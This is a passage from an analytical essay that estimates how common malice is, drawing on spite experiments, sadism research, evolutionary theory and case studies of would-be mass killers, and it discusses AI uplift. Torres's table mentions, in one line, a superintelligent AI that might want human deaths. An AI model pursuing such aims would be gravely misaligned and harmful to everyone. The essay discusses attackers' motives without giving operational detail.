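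Abbink and Sadrieh (2008), in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, tried to remove unfairness as well. They paid 40 students at Tilburg University to rate magazine advertisements over several rounds. Each student had an anonymous partner with the same expected pay, and after each round could destroy up to 80 cents of the partner's pay. The student neither lost nor gained money by doing this. In one version, the partner could see exactly what the student had done, and students destroyed money in 8.5 per cent of decisions. In the other, a random loss of up to €1.60 also reduced the partner's pay, so the partner usually couldn't tell who was responsible, and students destroyed money in 39.4 per cent of decisions.

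Abbink and Sadrieh attribute the difference to fear of retaliation, since students who could hide were no less kind by nature than those who could not. In both versions, destruction jumped in the final round, when retaliation was no longer possible. They conclude that people enjoy being nasty, but acknowledge that some may have destroyed money because they expected their partners to do the same. Boredom with rating advertisements could also have contributed. Because destruction was free, the result shows only that many of the students' weights were slightly below zero, if they were acting on a stable preference at all.

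*The Moral Costs of Nastiness* (Abbink and Herrmann, 2009) reports a later version in which people had to pay to destroy their partner's money and played only once. They destroyed more when there was a chance that their partner would lose the money anyway. Hiding had no strategic advantage in a single round, so people probably destroyed more because they felt less guilty about a loss that might have happened without them.

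These results extend beyond a few groups of students. *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2025) combined 95 studies with 24,086 participants in 38 countries. On average, people destroyed money in about 30 per cent of decisions, and about 20 per cent of the money they could have destroyed. Unpublished studies found no less destruction than published ones, so publication bias does not seem to have inflated the figures.

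The rate of harm varied widely between games around the 30 per cent average. In vendetta games, where two players take turns to steal from each other at a cost, people chose to do harm in 60 per cent of decisions. In games that began with a chance to cooperate and then allowed rounds of punishment, they did so in only 14 per cent. People also seemed to destroy less when others could watch them, and destroyed more when someone in authority pressed them to. The 30 per cent is therefore a share of decisions made under particular conditions, and does not mean that 30 per cent of people are spiteful.

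### How strongly people weigh a stranger's loss

Levine estimated the weights themselves from another game, the ultimatum game, in which one player demands a share of $10 and a second player accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Someone who refuses a demand for $7 gives up $3 to cost a stranger $7, which implies a weight below −3/7, or about −0.43. In the data Levine used, people refused about a third of such demands.

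He needed a second game to measure how generous the kinder players were. On its last move, a player could take $3.20 and leave the other with $0.80, or take $1.60 and leave the other with $6.40. The second option costs the player $1.60 and gives the other $5.60 more, which is worthwhile for anyone with a weight above 2/7, or 0.29. About 18 per cent of players chose it.

Levine also found that fixed weights could not explain the results. If weights were fixed, people spiteful enough to refuse so many offers would have demanded more than they did when it was their turn. He therefore assumed that everyone's weight on another player rises if that player seems kind and falls if that player seems spiteful. The table gives his estimates, along with the weight each type would place on a stranger of average kindness.

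| Type | Share of players | Basic weight | Weight on an average stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiteful | 20% | −0.9 | about −0.69 |
| Normal | 52% | −0.22 | about −0.22 |
| Altruistic | 28% | 0.29 | about 0.13 |

On these figures, one person in five would pay up to 69 cents to make a stranger lose a dollar, and more than half of the population would pay up to 22 cents. The estimates are rough, because any basic weight between −0.73 and the lower limit of −1 could have fitted the spiteful group, and dividing people into three types was a simplification.

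In *Minimally Acceptable Altruism and the Ultimatum Game* (2006), the economist Julio Rotemberg argues that people can't be as spiteful as Levine's model implies, because there would then be vandalism everywhere and the police could not prevent it all. He also cites experiments by Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin in which 73 per cent of people gave up 100 units to give someone else 400, which even the altruists in Levine's model would have refused to do. Hardly anyone in the experiments made a significant sacrifice to hurt another person.

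Rotemberg suggests instead that most people are mildly kind to strangers, but become angry at anyone who falls below a minimum standard of decency, and then enjoy hurting that person. In his view, the player who refuses $3 is punishing greed. This seems closer to ordinary experience than the view that most people wish strangers ill. His explanation does not easily account for the hidden destruction at Tilburg, where the partner had done nothing wrong, unless the students were angry about what they expected the partner to do.

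Psychologists have a simpler way of sorting people, which they call social value orientation. In a typical question, a person chooses one of three ways to divide points with a stranger:

- 480 for himself and 480 for the stranger
- 540 for himself and 280 for the stranger
- 480 for himself and 80 for the stranger

People who consistently choose the first are prosocial, those who choose the second are individualists, and those who choose the third are competitors. A competitor gives up 60 points to leave the stranger 200 worse off, which implies a weight below −0.3. Pletzer (2018) estimates that about 12 per cent of people are competitors, while other estimates run from 5 to 10 per cent. In most samples, more than half are prosocial.

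A competitor may choose the third option because he wants to win and it gives him the largest lead. He could be satisfied by a game in which he gained 400 points and nobody lost any. The three-option test cannot detect someone who would accept any loss to hurt the stranger, because none of its options would reveal this. Longer tests can. They classify people as aggressive if they minimise the other person's points without regard to their own, and researchers usually find hardly any such people. The points in these tests are also often imaginary, so people may lose nothing by answering competitively.

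### Everyday sadism

None of these games measures whether people enjoy the victim's distress. Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013) tried to measure this in *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism*, using two experiments, each with 71 psychology students who had also completed personality questionnaires.

In the first experiment, the students chose one of four unpleasant jobs: killing bugs, helping the experimenter kill them, cleaning dirty toilets, or enduring icy water. The bugs were woodlice called Muffin, Ike and Tootsie, and the killing was done with a coffee grinder that made a crunching noise. Unknown to the students, a barrier kept the bugs safe. Nineteen students chose to kill the bugs and another 19 chose to help.

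Students who scored higher on a sadism questionnaire, which included statements such as "Hurting people is exciting", were more likely to choose killing bugs. A score one standard deviation higher went with roughly double the odds. High scorers who killed bugs also reported more pleasure afterwards than high scorers who did another job. But the link between sadism and the choice of job was statistically significant only after Buckels and colleagues allowed for sex and fear of bugs, and the estimate was very uncertain. The 27 per cent who killed bugs are certainly not all sadists, because every job on offer was nasty.

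The second experiment came closer to a test of malice. Students played a reaction game against a fictitious opponent, and the winner of each round could blast the loser with loud noise. The opponent never did. Some students could deliver the noise straight away, and those who scored higher in sadism or psychopathy used louder and longer blasts. Others had to count letters in a page of nonsense text before each blast. How often they did this work correlated 0.40 with sadism but only 0.22 with psychopathy.

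The students who counted letters took on a little extra work to hurt someone who had done them no harm, which is spite in the strict sense. But this part of the study had only 39 students. When Buckels and colleagues allowed for the other dark traits, the result for sadism narrowly missed statistical significance. The harm was also at most a few seconds of noise about as loud as a lawnmower.

Later research has cast doubt on whether sadism is a separate trait. PsyPost's *New psychology study shows how a dark trait predicts a disturbing kind of pleasure* describes a more recent study with bug-grinding and noise-blast tasks, in which psychopathy was the best predictor of sadistic pleasure. Questionnaires on sadism and psychopathy also overlap so much that they may measure the same thing. *The next distinction without a difference*, an entry in FORRT's database of replication studies, reports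 that a second study confirmed this overlap. If existing questionnaires do measure the same thing, they cannot distinguish between people who want others to suffer and people who merely don't care, which is the distinction that matters most here.

### What people admit in surveys

Surveys can reach far more people than laboratory studies, but their results depend heavily on the questions. In 2021, Ana Sanz-García and colleagues combined studies of psychopathy in the general adult population and estimated that 4.5 per cent of adults have it. The estimate was 1.2 per cent when they used only studies based on the standard clinical checklist. Dark traits vary by degree, so any such percentage also depends on where researchers set the cutoff.

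A questionnaire on dark traits asks people whether they would like to make some people suffer, even if it meant going to hell with them. Of the more than 37,000 people who have answered, over 16 per cent agreed or strongly agreed. Taken literally, their answers mean they would accept endless torment to see somebody else hurt, which implies a weight far below −1.

Hardly any of them can have meant this literally. Many were probably thinking of a particular person who had wronged them, or of murderers and child abusers, and used the question to express their anger. If so, they were aggrieved rather than malicious towards people in general. Others may have been joking. In a 2013 poll by the American firm Public Policy Polling, 4 per cent of voters said that shape-shifting reptiles controlled the world, and probably not all of them believed it.

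Careless answers distort a survey most when it measures something rare. Suppose that 1 per cent of people hold some extreme view, and that 5 per cent of respondents tick boxes at random on a five-point scale. Two of the five boxes count as agreement, so random ticking adds 2 percentage points. About 3 per cent of respondents then appear to hold the view, but two thirds of them ticked at random.

Random answering can't account for most of the 16 per cent, since about 40 per cent of respondents would have had to answer at random. But it could easily account for every reported case of something as rare as a wish to kill everyone. Asking twice in different words helps, because a random respondent will agree both times only 16 per cent of the time. In the example, this would cut the false cases from 2 per cent of the sample to 0.8 per cent, which is still far too many if the true figure is one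 in a million. Someone who is joking can also give the same answer twice.

### Why evolution rarely favours spite

Evolutionary theory gives an independent reason to expect pure spite to be rare. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 that natural selection favours helping another animal when

*r* × *b* > *c*

where *c* is the cost to the helper and *b* the benefit to the other, both measured in offspring, and *r* is how closely the two are related compared with the average in the population. In 1970 he applied the rule to harm. Harm makes *b* negative, so the left side is positive only if *r* is negative too. The victim must be less closely related to the attacker than an average member of the population is.

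An animal counts as part of its own population and is perfectly related to itself, so the others must be slightly less related to it than average. In a population of *N* animals, their typical relatedness to it is −1/(*N* − 1). With five animals this is −1/4, and selection favours spite if the victim loses more than four times what the attacker does. With 1,001 animals it is −1/1,000, so the victim must lose more than a thousand times as much. Hamilton concluded that selection would favour spite only in very small populations, or where animals could pick out victims that were unusually distant relatives.

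A few animals do meet these conditions. Some larvae of the parasitic wasp *Copidosoma floridanum* develop into soldiers that never reproduce. They kill less closely related larvae inside the same caterpillar, which leaves the food to their own sisters and brothers.

Hamilton's definition of spite concerns an act's effects on offspring, not the actor's desires. A man who spends years on revenge may want only his enemy's pain, even if his temper evolved because a reputation for revenge protected his ancestors. Evolution can therefore produce real malice as a by-product of self-defence. This suggests that people will usually direct their malice at rivals and wrongdoers, as they mostly did in the experiments. The argument does not apply to an AI system, which has no ancestors of this kind.

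### From a few pounds to mass death

Very little of this evidence bears directly on whether anyone wants mass death. The victims in the laboratory lost a few pounds that they had acquired within the past hour, and nobody had to watch them suffer. The experimenters had also given participants a way to destroy money, which could suggest that using it was part of the game. A person willing to destroy another participant's money might be horrified by the idea of breaking a stranger's arm.

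Comparing laboratory experiments with the murder rate suggests roughly how steeply willingness to harm falls as the harm grows. The United Nations estimates that there were about 458,000 intentional killings in 2021, or roughly one for every 17,000 people alive. In the laboratory, people destroyed money in about 30 per cent of decisions, some 5,000 times as often. The comparison is crude, because prison deters murder and many killers have some motive other than malice.

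Nobody knows how much rarer it is to want to kill nearly everyone than to kill one person. If it is a thousand times rarer, about 470 people in the world want to, and if it is a million times rarer, probably nobody does. The experiments on spite are equally compatible with both possibilities.

These studies are better evidence about when ordinary people do minor harm. People did more harm when they could hide, when the victim seemed not to deserve what he had, and, in the destruction games, when it was free. A technology that made harm cheap and untraceable would recreate some of those conditions, so it seems reasonable to expect more petty sabotage. It is much less certain that killing would increase too, because fear of getting caught is only one of the things that stop people from killing.

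### Whether clever people are less malicious

The earlier calculation of how many people are both able and malicious depended on whether the two qualities go together. Psychologists have proposed reasons to expect a link in either direction. The "evil genius" hypothesis is that clever people are better at exploiting others and so become more inclined to do it. The compensation hypothesis is that less clever people turn to manipulation because they do badly in honest competition.

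Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues tested both hypotheses in 2013 by combining 48 samples of people who had taken an intelligence test and a questionnaire on psychopathy, narcissism or Machiavellianism. The average correlations between intelligence and these traits were close to zero, which gave little support to either hypothesis. Moritz Michels's larger meta-analysis, published in 2022, also found no strong link.

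In 2019, Olga Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues found an average correlation of −0.07 between psychopathy and intelligence. Superficial charm and manipulation were associated with slightly higher intelligence, and lack of remorse and empathy with slightly lower. For antisocial personality disorder, a diagnosis based largely on repeated lawbreaking and aggression, the correlation was −0.13.

A correlation of −0.07 is tiny. If both traits follow a bell curve, the most psychopathic 1 per cent of people have an average IQ of about 97. Among people with an IQ of 145, about 0.55 per cent, or one in 180, would belong to that group, compared with 1 per cent if there were no link. High intelligence would then roughly halve the rate of extreme psychopathy but not eliminate it.

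The earlier example assumed that people who want to kill are 7.5 IQ points below average. When only one adult in 100,000 had the ability, this gap reduced the number of able and malicious people by a factor of about ten. A gap of 3 points would reduce it by a factor of less than three, so if people who want to kill are like psychopaths in intelligence, low intelligence provides less protection than the example suggested. But psychopathy is mostly indifference to others, and no meta-analysis has measured how intelligence relates to a wish for mass death.

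There are other reasons for caution. Many of the samples are made up of students, whose intelligence varies less than the public's, which tends to shrink correlations. Clever people may also be better at hiding unpleasant traits on a questionnaire. An average over thousands of ordinary people could miss a pattern that appears only at the extremes, where there are hardly any data.

Ability also includes discipline, because a difficult attack might need years of careful work. The students who scored high on sadism in the noise-blast experiment tended to be less conscientious (a correlation of −0.28). If that figure held in general, the most sadistic 1 per cent of people would on average be less conscientious than about three quarters of the population. The sample was small, but the result supports the suspicion that malicious people lack discipline more often than they lack intelligence.

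Intelligence can also make people behave better without making them kinder. In a 2019 study, Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos grouped students by intelligence and had them play a repeated game in which each pair could cooperate or cheat. The more intelligent groups eventually cooperated much more when the game was likely to continue. The researchers explained this mainly by strategy, since these students were better at seeing that cheating now would hurt them later. An intelligent malicious person could cooperate for the same reason.

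### Criminals with very high IQs

Convicted offenders score on average about eight points below other people on intelligence tests. The criminologist James Oleson wondered whether this was partly because clever criminals escape conviction, and his book *Criminal Genius* (2016) reports a survey meant to reach them. He asked 465 people with an average IQ of about 149 whether they had ever committed any of 72 offences, from the trivial to murder. He compared them with 756 people whose average IQ was about 115, and also interviewed 44 participants.

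The people with very high IQs reported somewhat more offending than the comparison group. This is some evidence against the idea that great intelligence keeps people law-abiding, but the sample was far from random. Oleson recruited many of the high-IQ group through a society for people with exceptional test scores. Those who join such a society may be lonelier or more resentful than equally clever people who don't, and members with interesting crimes to report may have been keener to answer the survey. Respondents could also have invented offences to seem interesting, or concealed serious ones.

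Many of the offences were also minor or had an obvious selfish purpose. Someone who cheats on his taxes or takes drugs breaks the law without wishing anyone harm. The survey is therefore better evidence that very clever people commit crimes than that they are malicious.

Prison samples give a distorted picture. If 500 clever and 500 average people commit the same crime, and the police catch 20 per cent of the clever offenders and 60 per cent of the average ones, the prison will hold 100 clever offenders and 300 average ones. Anyone who tested the prisoners would conclude that clever people commit a quarter of these crimes, when they commit half.

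### Educated terrorists and the selection effect

Terrorists, unlike convicts, are often better educated than the people around them. Alan Krueger and Jitka Malečková compared 129 dead fighters of Hezbollah, the Lebanese militant group, with Lebanese people of similar age. Forty-seven per cent of the fighters had at least a secondary education, compared with 38 per cent of the population, and the fighters were slightly less likely to be poor.

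For *Engineers of Jihad* (2016), the sociologist Diego Gambetta and the political scientist Steffen Hertog collected the biographies of 497 violent Islamists from Muslim countries. They could identify the university subject of 207, of whom 93 (45 per cent) had studied engineering. That is far above engineering's share of students in those countries.

To explain why so many extremists were engineers, Gambetta and Hertog argued that many graduates in these countries had worked hard for a demanding degree and then found no job to match it. Engineers were not unusually common among extremists in Saudi Arabia, where they could find good work. Gambetta and Hertog also thought that engineering attracts more people who like order and clear answers, and that such people find rigid ideologies appealing. There were also engineers among far-right extremists. They doubted that terrorist groups recruited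 engineers to build bombs, because left-wing groups also needed bombs and had few engineers.

The frustrated graduate acts from a grievance and the lover of order acts for a cause, so neither explanation involves malice. Each would be dangerous partly because he is competent. The figures also do not mean that engineers are likely to become terrorists. There are millions of engineers in the Muslim world, so even if the true number of violent ones were a hundred times the 93 in the sample, they would be less than 1 per cent of the total.

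The education of known terrorists is also weak evidence of who wants to become one. The political scientist Ethan Bueno de Mesquita pointed out in 2005 that terrorist groups often have more volunteers than they need and can choose the most capable. So members may be better educated than the public even if volunteers are less educated.

Success selects for ability even more strongly than recruitment does. Suppose that 10,000 people want to carry out a difficult attack, 100 of them are able to, and 10 of those succeed. A historian who studied only the 10 successful attackers would find that all of them were highly skilled, and could easily conclude that malice and brilliance go together. But the example assumes no such link, and 99 per cent of the people who wanted to carry out the attack lacked the skill.

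If a new tool then made 5,000 of the 10,000 capable of an attack and a tenth of them still succeeded, there would be 500 successful attacks instead of 10. Only about 10 of the successful attackers could have done it without the tool, and the other 490 would be very different from past attackers. A security service that had learned from past cases to watch for gifted scientists would miss most of them.

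Failed attacks are a better guide to what motivated people are like, because they include attempts by people without the skill to succeed. But they leave out people who never tried because they knew they would fail, and the plots police discover are mainly those of careless people. In the example, even a complete list of attempts by the 100 able people would include 90 failures but miss the other 9,900 people.

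## What skilled people who attempted mass harm wanted

Writers who want an example of a malicious genius usually choose Theodore Kaczynski, Bruce Ivins or the cult Aum Shinrikyo. Specialists in terrorism add R.I.S.E., a group of Chicago students who planned in the early 1970s to kill off humanity. The man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in 2025 had less skill than most of these attackers, but he wanted all life on Earth to end. It is hard to establish what any of them hoped to get from killing, because most of the evidence comes from the attackers' own accounts or from officials building a case.

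### Kaczynski's two explanations

Kaczynski was brilliant. He entered Harvard at 16, earned a doctorate at Michigan and taught mathematics at Berkeley before moving to a cabin in Montana. Between 1978 and 1995 he mailed or placed 16 bombs, which killed three people and injured 23.

Kaczynski explained himself publicly in a 35,000-word manifesto, which two American newspapers jointly published in September 1995. He argued that industrial society was destroying human freedom, and said he had needed to kill people to get this message noticed. Barnett, in *20 Years Later*, reads the manifesto as an attempt to rouse like-minded environmental extremists. Kaczynski's lawyers wanted to argue that he was mentally impaired, but according to Quimbee's case summary, *United States v. Kaczynski*, he objected strongly and preferred to call the bombings self-defence against technological society.

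In private, Kaczynski gave a different explanation. According to the Deseret News' *Kaczynski faces term as revenge slayer*, he wrote in his journal, "My motive for doing what I am going to do is simply personal revenge". He also wrote that he believed in nothing, including the worship of nature, and that he often threw cans away in woods that loggers had already cut. But in the entry about revenge he added that publicity for his crime might stir up interest in the problem of technology, so he had given the cause some thought before he acted.

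In 1995 Kaczynski offered to give up terrorism if a newspaper published his manifesto. A man who wanted only revenge would have had less reason to make that offer. Kaczynski sent no more bombs in the about seven months between the manifesto's publication and his arrest in April 1996, but this is weak evidence that he would have kept his word, because he had once gone six years between attacks.

He mostly chose victims he blamed for something, such as scientists, businessmen and a lobbyist. The main exception was in 1979, when he tried to destroy an airliner with nearly 80 people on board. In a 1995 letter he said that he had meant to kill business people, and that he was now glad the attempt had failed because innocent passengers would have died too. After he killed the owner of a computer shop in 1985, he noted that the reward offered for the killer was rather flattering. He also noted with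 approval that his victim had probably felt nothing, which would likely have disappointed a sadist.

The two explanations fit together if Kaczynski hated technology because it had intruded on his own life. Before the trial, the lead prosecutor, Robert Cleary, similarly described the motive as revenge on a society that intruded on the life Kaczynski had chosen, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Diary Allegedly Says Kaczynski Planned to Kill*. On this reading, Kaczynski was an aggrieved agent with an unusually elaborate theory. He did want harm as an end, but mainly harm to people he held responsible.

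### The case against Ivins

It isn't certain that Ivins attacked anyone. He was a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland, where he had worked on anthrax vaccines for many years. He killed himself in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing to charge him with sending the anthrax letters of 2001. In 2010 the Justice Department and the FBI closed the case and concluded that he had acted alone, but no court tested their evidence.

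A committee of the National Academies reviewed the scientific evidence in the case in 2011. Investigators had traced the anthrax to a flask in Ivins's charge. The committee found the genetic evidence consistent with this but said that it was impossible to establish where the anthrax came from using the science alone. It did not judge the rest of the FBI's case, such as Ivins's unusual late hours in the laboratory, so it did not clear him. But many other people had access to material from the flask. Amodei is right to say only that Ivins "seems to have orchestrated" the attacks.

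The investigators thought that Ivins feared for his vaccine programme and expected an anthrax scare to revive it. They also described a history of mental illness and obsessive grudges. If they were right about the programme, the deaths were a means to protect his work and his standing. However, Ivins never confessed, and the investigators proposed this motive after they had decided he was guilty. If somebody else sent the letters, the motive is unknown.

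The letters suggest that the sender was not trying to kill as many people as possible. They warned of anthrax or a similar danger, and the first ones told the reader to take penicillin, though the later ones, to two senators, did not. If the sender was one of the country's leading anthrax researchers, incompetence is a less plausible explanation for the low death toll than it would be for most attackers.

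### Asahara's aims and Endo's skills

In a footnote, Amodei calls Seiichi Endo the leader of Aum Shinrikyo. The leader was Shoko Asahara, a former yoga teacher with no scientific training. Endo had trained in virology at Kyoto University and ran the cult's biological work. The mistake makes Endo look like a lone malicious genius, when the aim came from Asahara and the skill from Endo and the cult's other scientists.

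Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023), in *Existential Terrorism*, describe how Asahara became absorbed in apocalyptic literature and came to believe that Aum had to start the final war, from which he would emerge as a new Christ. After the cult failed to win seats in the Japanese parliament, it sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, as well as a machine to cause earthquakes. Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, adds that the cult expected people with great karma and those under its protection to survive. Asahara also taught that killing could benefit the victim's soul, so a follower could commit murder believing that it helped the victim.

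Kallenborn and Ackerman link the nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in March 1995 to the cult's belief in a coming apocalypse, as does Torres. Asahara may have wanted the world to end eventually, but the attack's immediate purpose seems to have been more practical. He expected the police to raid the cult, and Japanese courts found that he ordered the attack to disrupt them. The trains were heading for a station beside the police headquarters. An earlier gas attack, in the city of Matsumoto in 1994, targeted judges hearing a land dispute that involved the cult.

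The subway attack injured thousands of people and killed 12, 13 or 14, depending on the source, because the official count has risen over the years. The attackers had prepared in a hurry, which probably saved many lives. Endo had also tried to produce anthrax and Ebola, but according to Amodei he lacked the expertise and resources.

Endo's own motive is the hardest to establish. He may have believed the doctrine, or enjoyed his rank as one of the cult's "ministers". He may also have been afraid, because Aum had murdered members who tried to leave. The most skilled members of a murderous group are not necessarily the ones who most want to kill.

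### R.I.S.E. and its recruits

The founders of R.I.S.E., Allen Schwandner, 19, and Stephen Pera, 18, were college students. Pera had some laboratory experience, but neither was close to being a leading scientist. According to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism's Existential Threat*, the group wanted to destroy humanity and repopulate the Earth with a small number of environmentally conscious revolutionaries.

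Few attackers have aimed to kill more people than Schwandner and Pera, who thought the deaths would save the natural world. They planned to spare themselves and their friends, and Kallenborn and Ackerman point out that this limited the methods the group could use, because its members needed a planet they could live on. If Schwandner and Pera had believed that nature could recover with everyone alive, they might have had no reason to kill. Judging by what they said, they were ideological agents.

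Two recruits went to the police, who arrested Schwandner and Pera in January 1972. By then the plan had shrunk to the area around Chicago, and nobody was harmed. The two teenagers fled to Cuba before a trial could examine whether they meant what they said, but they had at least begun to prepare.

### The Palm Springs bomber

On 17 May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus, aged 25, set off a car bomb outside the Palm Springs clinic, killing himself and injuring four other people. He had no known scientific training. Pozzoli (2025, *Murder of the Universe?*) reports that he had experimented with home-made explosives, and investigators found that he had consulted an AI chat application. The Justice Department accused Daniel Park, who shared Bartkus's views, of sending him materials (*Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*). Robles (2025, *El 2025 estuvo marcado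 por el crimen en el Valle de Coachella*) writes that Park later died in federal custody and that the FBI's terrorism investigation was still open at the end of 2025.

Bartkus followed efilism, from "life" spelled backwards, whose adherents think all conscious life should end because it involves suffering. Officials first spoke of "anti-pro-life" writings, according to PBS News' *Authorities say suspect in California fertility clinic car bombing left behind 'anti-pro-life'* (2025). That made it sound as if he was angry about abortion, which the clinic did not offer. He also called himself a promortalist and used the two names interchangeably. Pozzoli says that promortalists think it better to stop existing but oppose harming others, while Baumgartner says in *Killing for Nothing* (2025) that they want beings to die sooner, voluntarily or not.

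An efilist who kills to prevent suffering is hard to call malicious, although his victims might well call him that. Baumgartner cites the extremism researcher Marc-André Argentino, who distinguishes efilism from nihilism because efilists believe they have a moral duty. Bartkus wrote that death should preferably be peaceful.

But he also had more personal reasons. The Intercept's *What is “Efilism,” the Obscure Anti-Natalist Ideology of the Palm Springs Bomber?* (2025) quotes a recording in which he says, "I'm angry that I exist". He complained that nobody had asked his consent before bringing him into the world. He also said he wanted to get people's attention, and he tried to broadcast the attack live. Pozzoli thinks he copied earlier killers so that people would take him seriously as a terrorist.

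In theory Bartkus wanted everyone dead, but he chose a target where he was unlikely to kill many people. He chose the fertility clinic as a symbol of reproduction, and its director said it had no patients that day. Reyes and Lawson (2026), in *Planning Commission approves permit to rebuild fertility clinic damaged in Palm Springs*, report that many of the embryos survived because staff and rescuers restored the power.

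Most people who share his beliefs do not act as he did. The YouTuber known as inmendham, who seems to have founded efilism, condemned the bombing the next day. A large efilist forum had rules against violent speech, though its moderators may partly have wanted to keep the forum from being banned. Other prominent efilists have excused violence or called for it. Counting the people who say life should end would greatly overstate the number willing to kill to end it.

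### How many of the cases are malicious

| Case | Ability | Likely motive | Did they seek as many deaths as possible? | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaczynski | brilliant mathematician, self-taught bomber | revenge, with a theory about technology | no, though he once tried to destroy an airliner | he worked alone and mostly chose individuals |
| Ivins, if guilty | leading anthrax researcher | his programme and his standing | apparently not | few letters, some with a warning |
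| Asahara, Endo and Aum | rich cult with trained scientists | prophecy and protection from the police | in doctrine, a world war; in practice, narrower aims | failed biological work and haste |
| R.I.S.E. | two students with limited training | saving nature by replacing humanity | yes, apart from a chosen few | recruits told the police |
| Bartkus | no known scientific training | ending suffering, anger and attention | in doctrine, all life; in practice, a symbolic target | limited means and an empty clinic |

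None of the five cases fits pure malice. Kaczynski's fits grievance, and he is the only one who clearly seems to have wanted harm as an end. The cases of Aum, R.I.S.E. and Bartkus fit ideology best. Ivins's fits status if the investigators were right; otherwise it cannot be classified. These motives can overlap. Aum's leader, Asahara, also had a status motive, since he expected to become a messiah, and Bartkus was plainly angry as well as committed to his ideology.

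Five cases are too few to show that purely malicious attackers are rare. If one in five skilled attackers were purely malicious, a random sample of five would still include none about a third of the time. Even if 45 per cent were, it would include none about one time in twenty. These five are not a random sample, so the true uncertainty is larger.

Attackers with little skill expressed the clearest hatred of people in general. Eric Harris, one of the two students who killed 13 people at Columbine High School in 1999, wrote in his journal that nobody should survive. The 2012 Sandy Hook school killer may have recorded videos in which the speaker supports the efilists because he hates "life and value". Bartkus treated the videos as genuine and listed their transcripts as recommended reading.

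Baumgartner describes online networks that celebrate such killers, including one that calls itself No Lives Matter. The FBI has more than 250 investigations connected to a related network called 764. Many followers seem to want fame and status among other followers, even when they talk only of annihilation. According to Baumgartner, two recent school attackers, Natalie Rupnow and Solomon Henderson, hoped to join the ranks of the killers they admired.

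### Torres's types of agent

Torres asks who would press a button that destroyed the world. To want human extinction, a person would have to accept his own death and also want everyone else to die. Most terrorists and governments fail the first condition, because they want to survive and change the world. An agent could still cripple civilisation permanently without meeting either condition. With both outcomes in mind, Torres distinguishes five types of agent:

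| Type | Examples Torres gives | What such an agent might want |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | a system that makes paperclips | almost anything, including human deaths |
| Idiosyncratic actors | the Columbine killers; Marvin Heemeyer | revenge for a personal grievance |
| Ecoterrorists | Kaczynski; James Lee | nature without people or without industry |
| Religious terrorists | Aum; Islamic State | a prophesied end of the world |
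| Rogue states | North Korea as a future world government | permanent control |

Heemeyer was a Colorado welder who took revenge on his town in 2004 by demolishing buildings with an armoured bulldozer. He was the only person who died, and some residents said he had tried not to hurt anyone. Torres uses him as a model of someone who might want to wreck civilisation without killing people. Lee took hostages at the Discovery Channel's offices in 2010 and demanded programmes that would discourage people from having children.

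Of the five main cases, Aum and R.I.S.E. fit these types well. Torres classes Kaczynski as an ecoterrorist, but Kaczynski's journal suggests that he belongs at least partly with the idiosyncratic actors, whom Torres considers the most numerous type. Bartkus fits none of the ideological types, because he objected to animal life as well as human life and did not believe in a god. Ivins, according to investigators, wanted to protect a vaccine programme, so he would have had no reason to press a button that left nobody to vaccinate.

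Torres's 2018 catalogue divided people with such desires by whether they wanted to kill everyone, kill a vast number of people, end civilisation or bring on an apocalypse. This division fits these cases better. Bartkus wanted the end of everyone, R.I.S.E. the death of nearly everyone, Kaczynski the end of industrial civilisation, and Asahara an apocalypse. It separates what people want to destroy from their reasons, since someone could want any of the four out of hatred, pity or faith.

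Torres thinks that the Columbine killers, Lee and Kaczynski would all probably have pressed a button that would achieve their aims. This is plausible for Harris, given his journal, but a guess for the others. Lee, for example, wanted people to stop having children, but he might have hesitated to sterilise everyone by force. A real attack would also take years of work, whereas a person might press a button in a moment of rage that would pass long before he could finish a weapon. The thought experiment is therefore a better guide to what would happen if destruction became easy than to how many people are working towards it now.

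Torres noted in 2016 that no notable group had wanted both to die and to kill everyone. The Heaven's Gate cult, for example, killed only its own 39 members. Bartkus wanted both, but he was an individual with at most one helper, so the observation about groups still seems to hold.

### Whether terrorists would or could destroy humanity

Kallenborn and Ackerman treat motive and capability separately. They consider it almost certain that at least a handful of the world's 8 billion people want to exterminate humanity, because people vary so much. Even if only one person in 2.7 billion wanted this, there would be about a 95 per cent chance that at least one such person was alive.

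They think an individual would find it much harder to destroy humanity than a group would, and that the members of a group would usually need a shared motive. Grievances and thrill-seeking rarely unite people around the death of everybody, so they look for ideologies that could. They identify three:

- the belief that the world must perish so that a better one can replace it
- the belief that nature would be better off without humans
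- the belief that preventing suffering matters above everything, which could make ending all life seem kind

Asahara held the first belief and R.I.S.E. the second. Kallenborn and Ackerman wrote in 2023 that no attacker they knew of had explicitly adopted the third. Less than two years later, Bartkus bombed the clinic for a doctrine very close to it. Their list was therefore a good forecast of motives, although Bartkus also acted out of a good deal of personal anger.

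Their claim about groups is only partly right. R.I.S.E. supports it, because recruits who did not share the founders' aim went to the police. But in Aum, thousands of followers gave money and labour without knowing about the weapons. Only a small circle had to share Asahara's aim, or be too afraid to refuse.

Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that terrorists could conceivably destroy humanity but are extremely unlikely to do so in the near or medium term. Those who have wanted to do it were far too weak. A severe enough attack would need scientific skill and resources far beyond those of a typical terrorist organisation, even one with state support. The five cases are consistent with this: Aum had money, scientists and several years, but killed a few dozen people at most.

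The conclusion is a judgment without a numerical probability. Kallenborn and Ackerman accept that failed attempts are a biased guide, because a successful one might look different, and that new technology could lower the barriers. AI that supplied missing skill would have helped Endo more than Kaczynski, who did not try to make anything as difficult as what Endo attempted.

They describe two indirect routes that need less ability. One is to sabotage a defence against another disaster, such as a mission to deflect an asteroid. This would work only if the disaster was already on its way. The other is to cause a harmful reaction by accident. A limited biological attack might lead governments to restrict research that would later be needed to stop a natural epidemic.

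None of the five attackers tried the first route. The anthrax letters, which killed five people, come closest to the second, though the reaction went the other way. American spending on biodefence rose from hundreds of millions of dollars a year to billions, and many more people began to work with dangerous germs. This may have improved the country's defences, but it also gave more people the training and access that Ivins had, so more people would be capable of such an attack in future.

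### What the record leaves out

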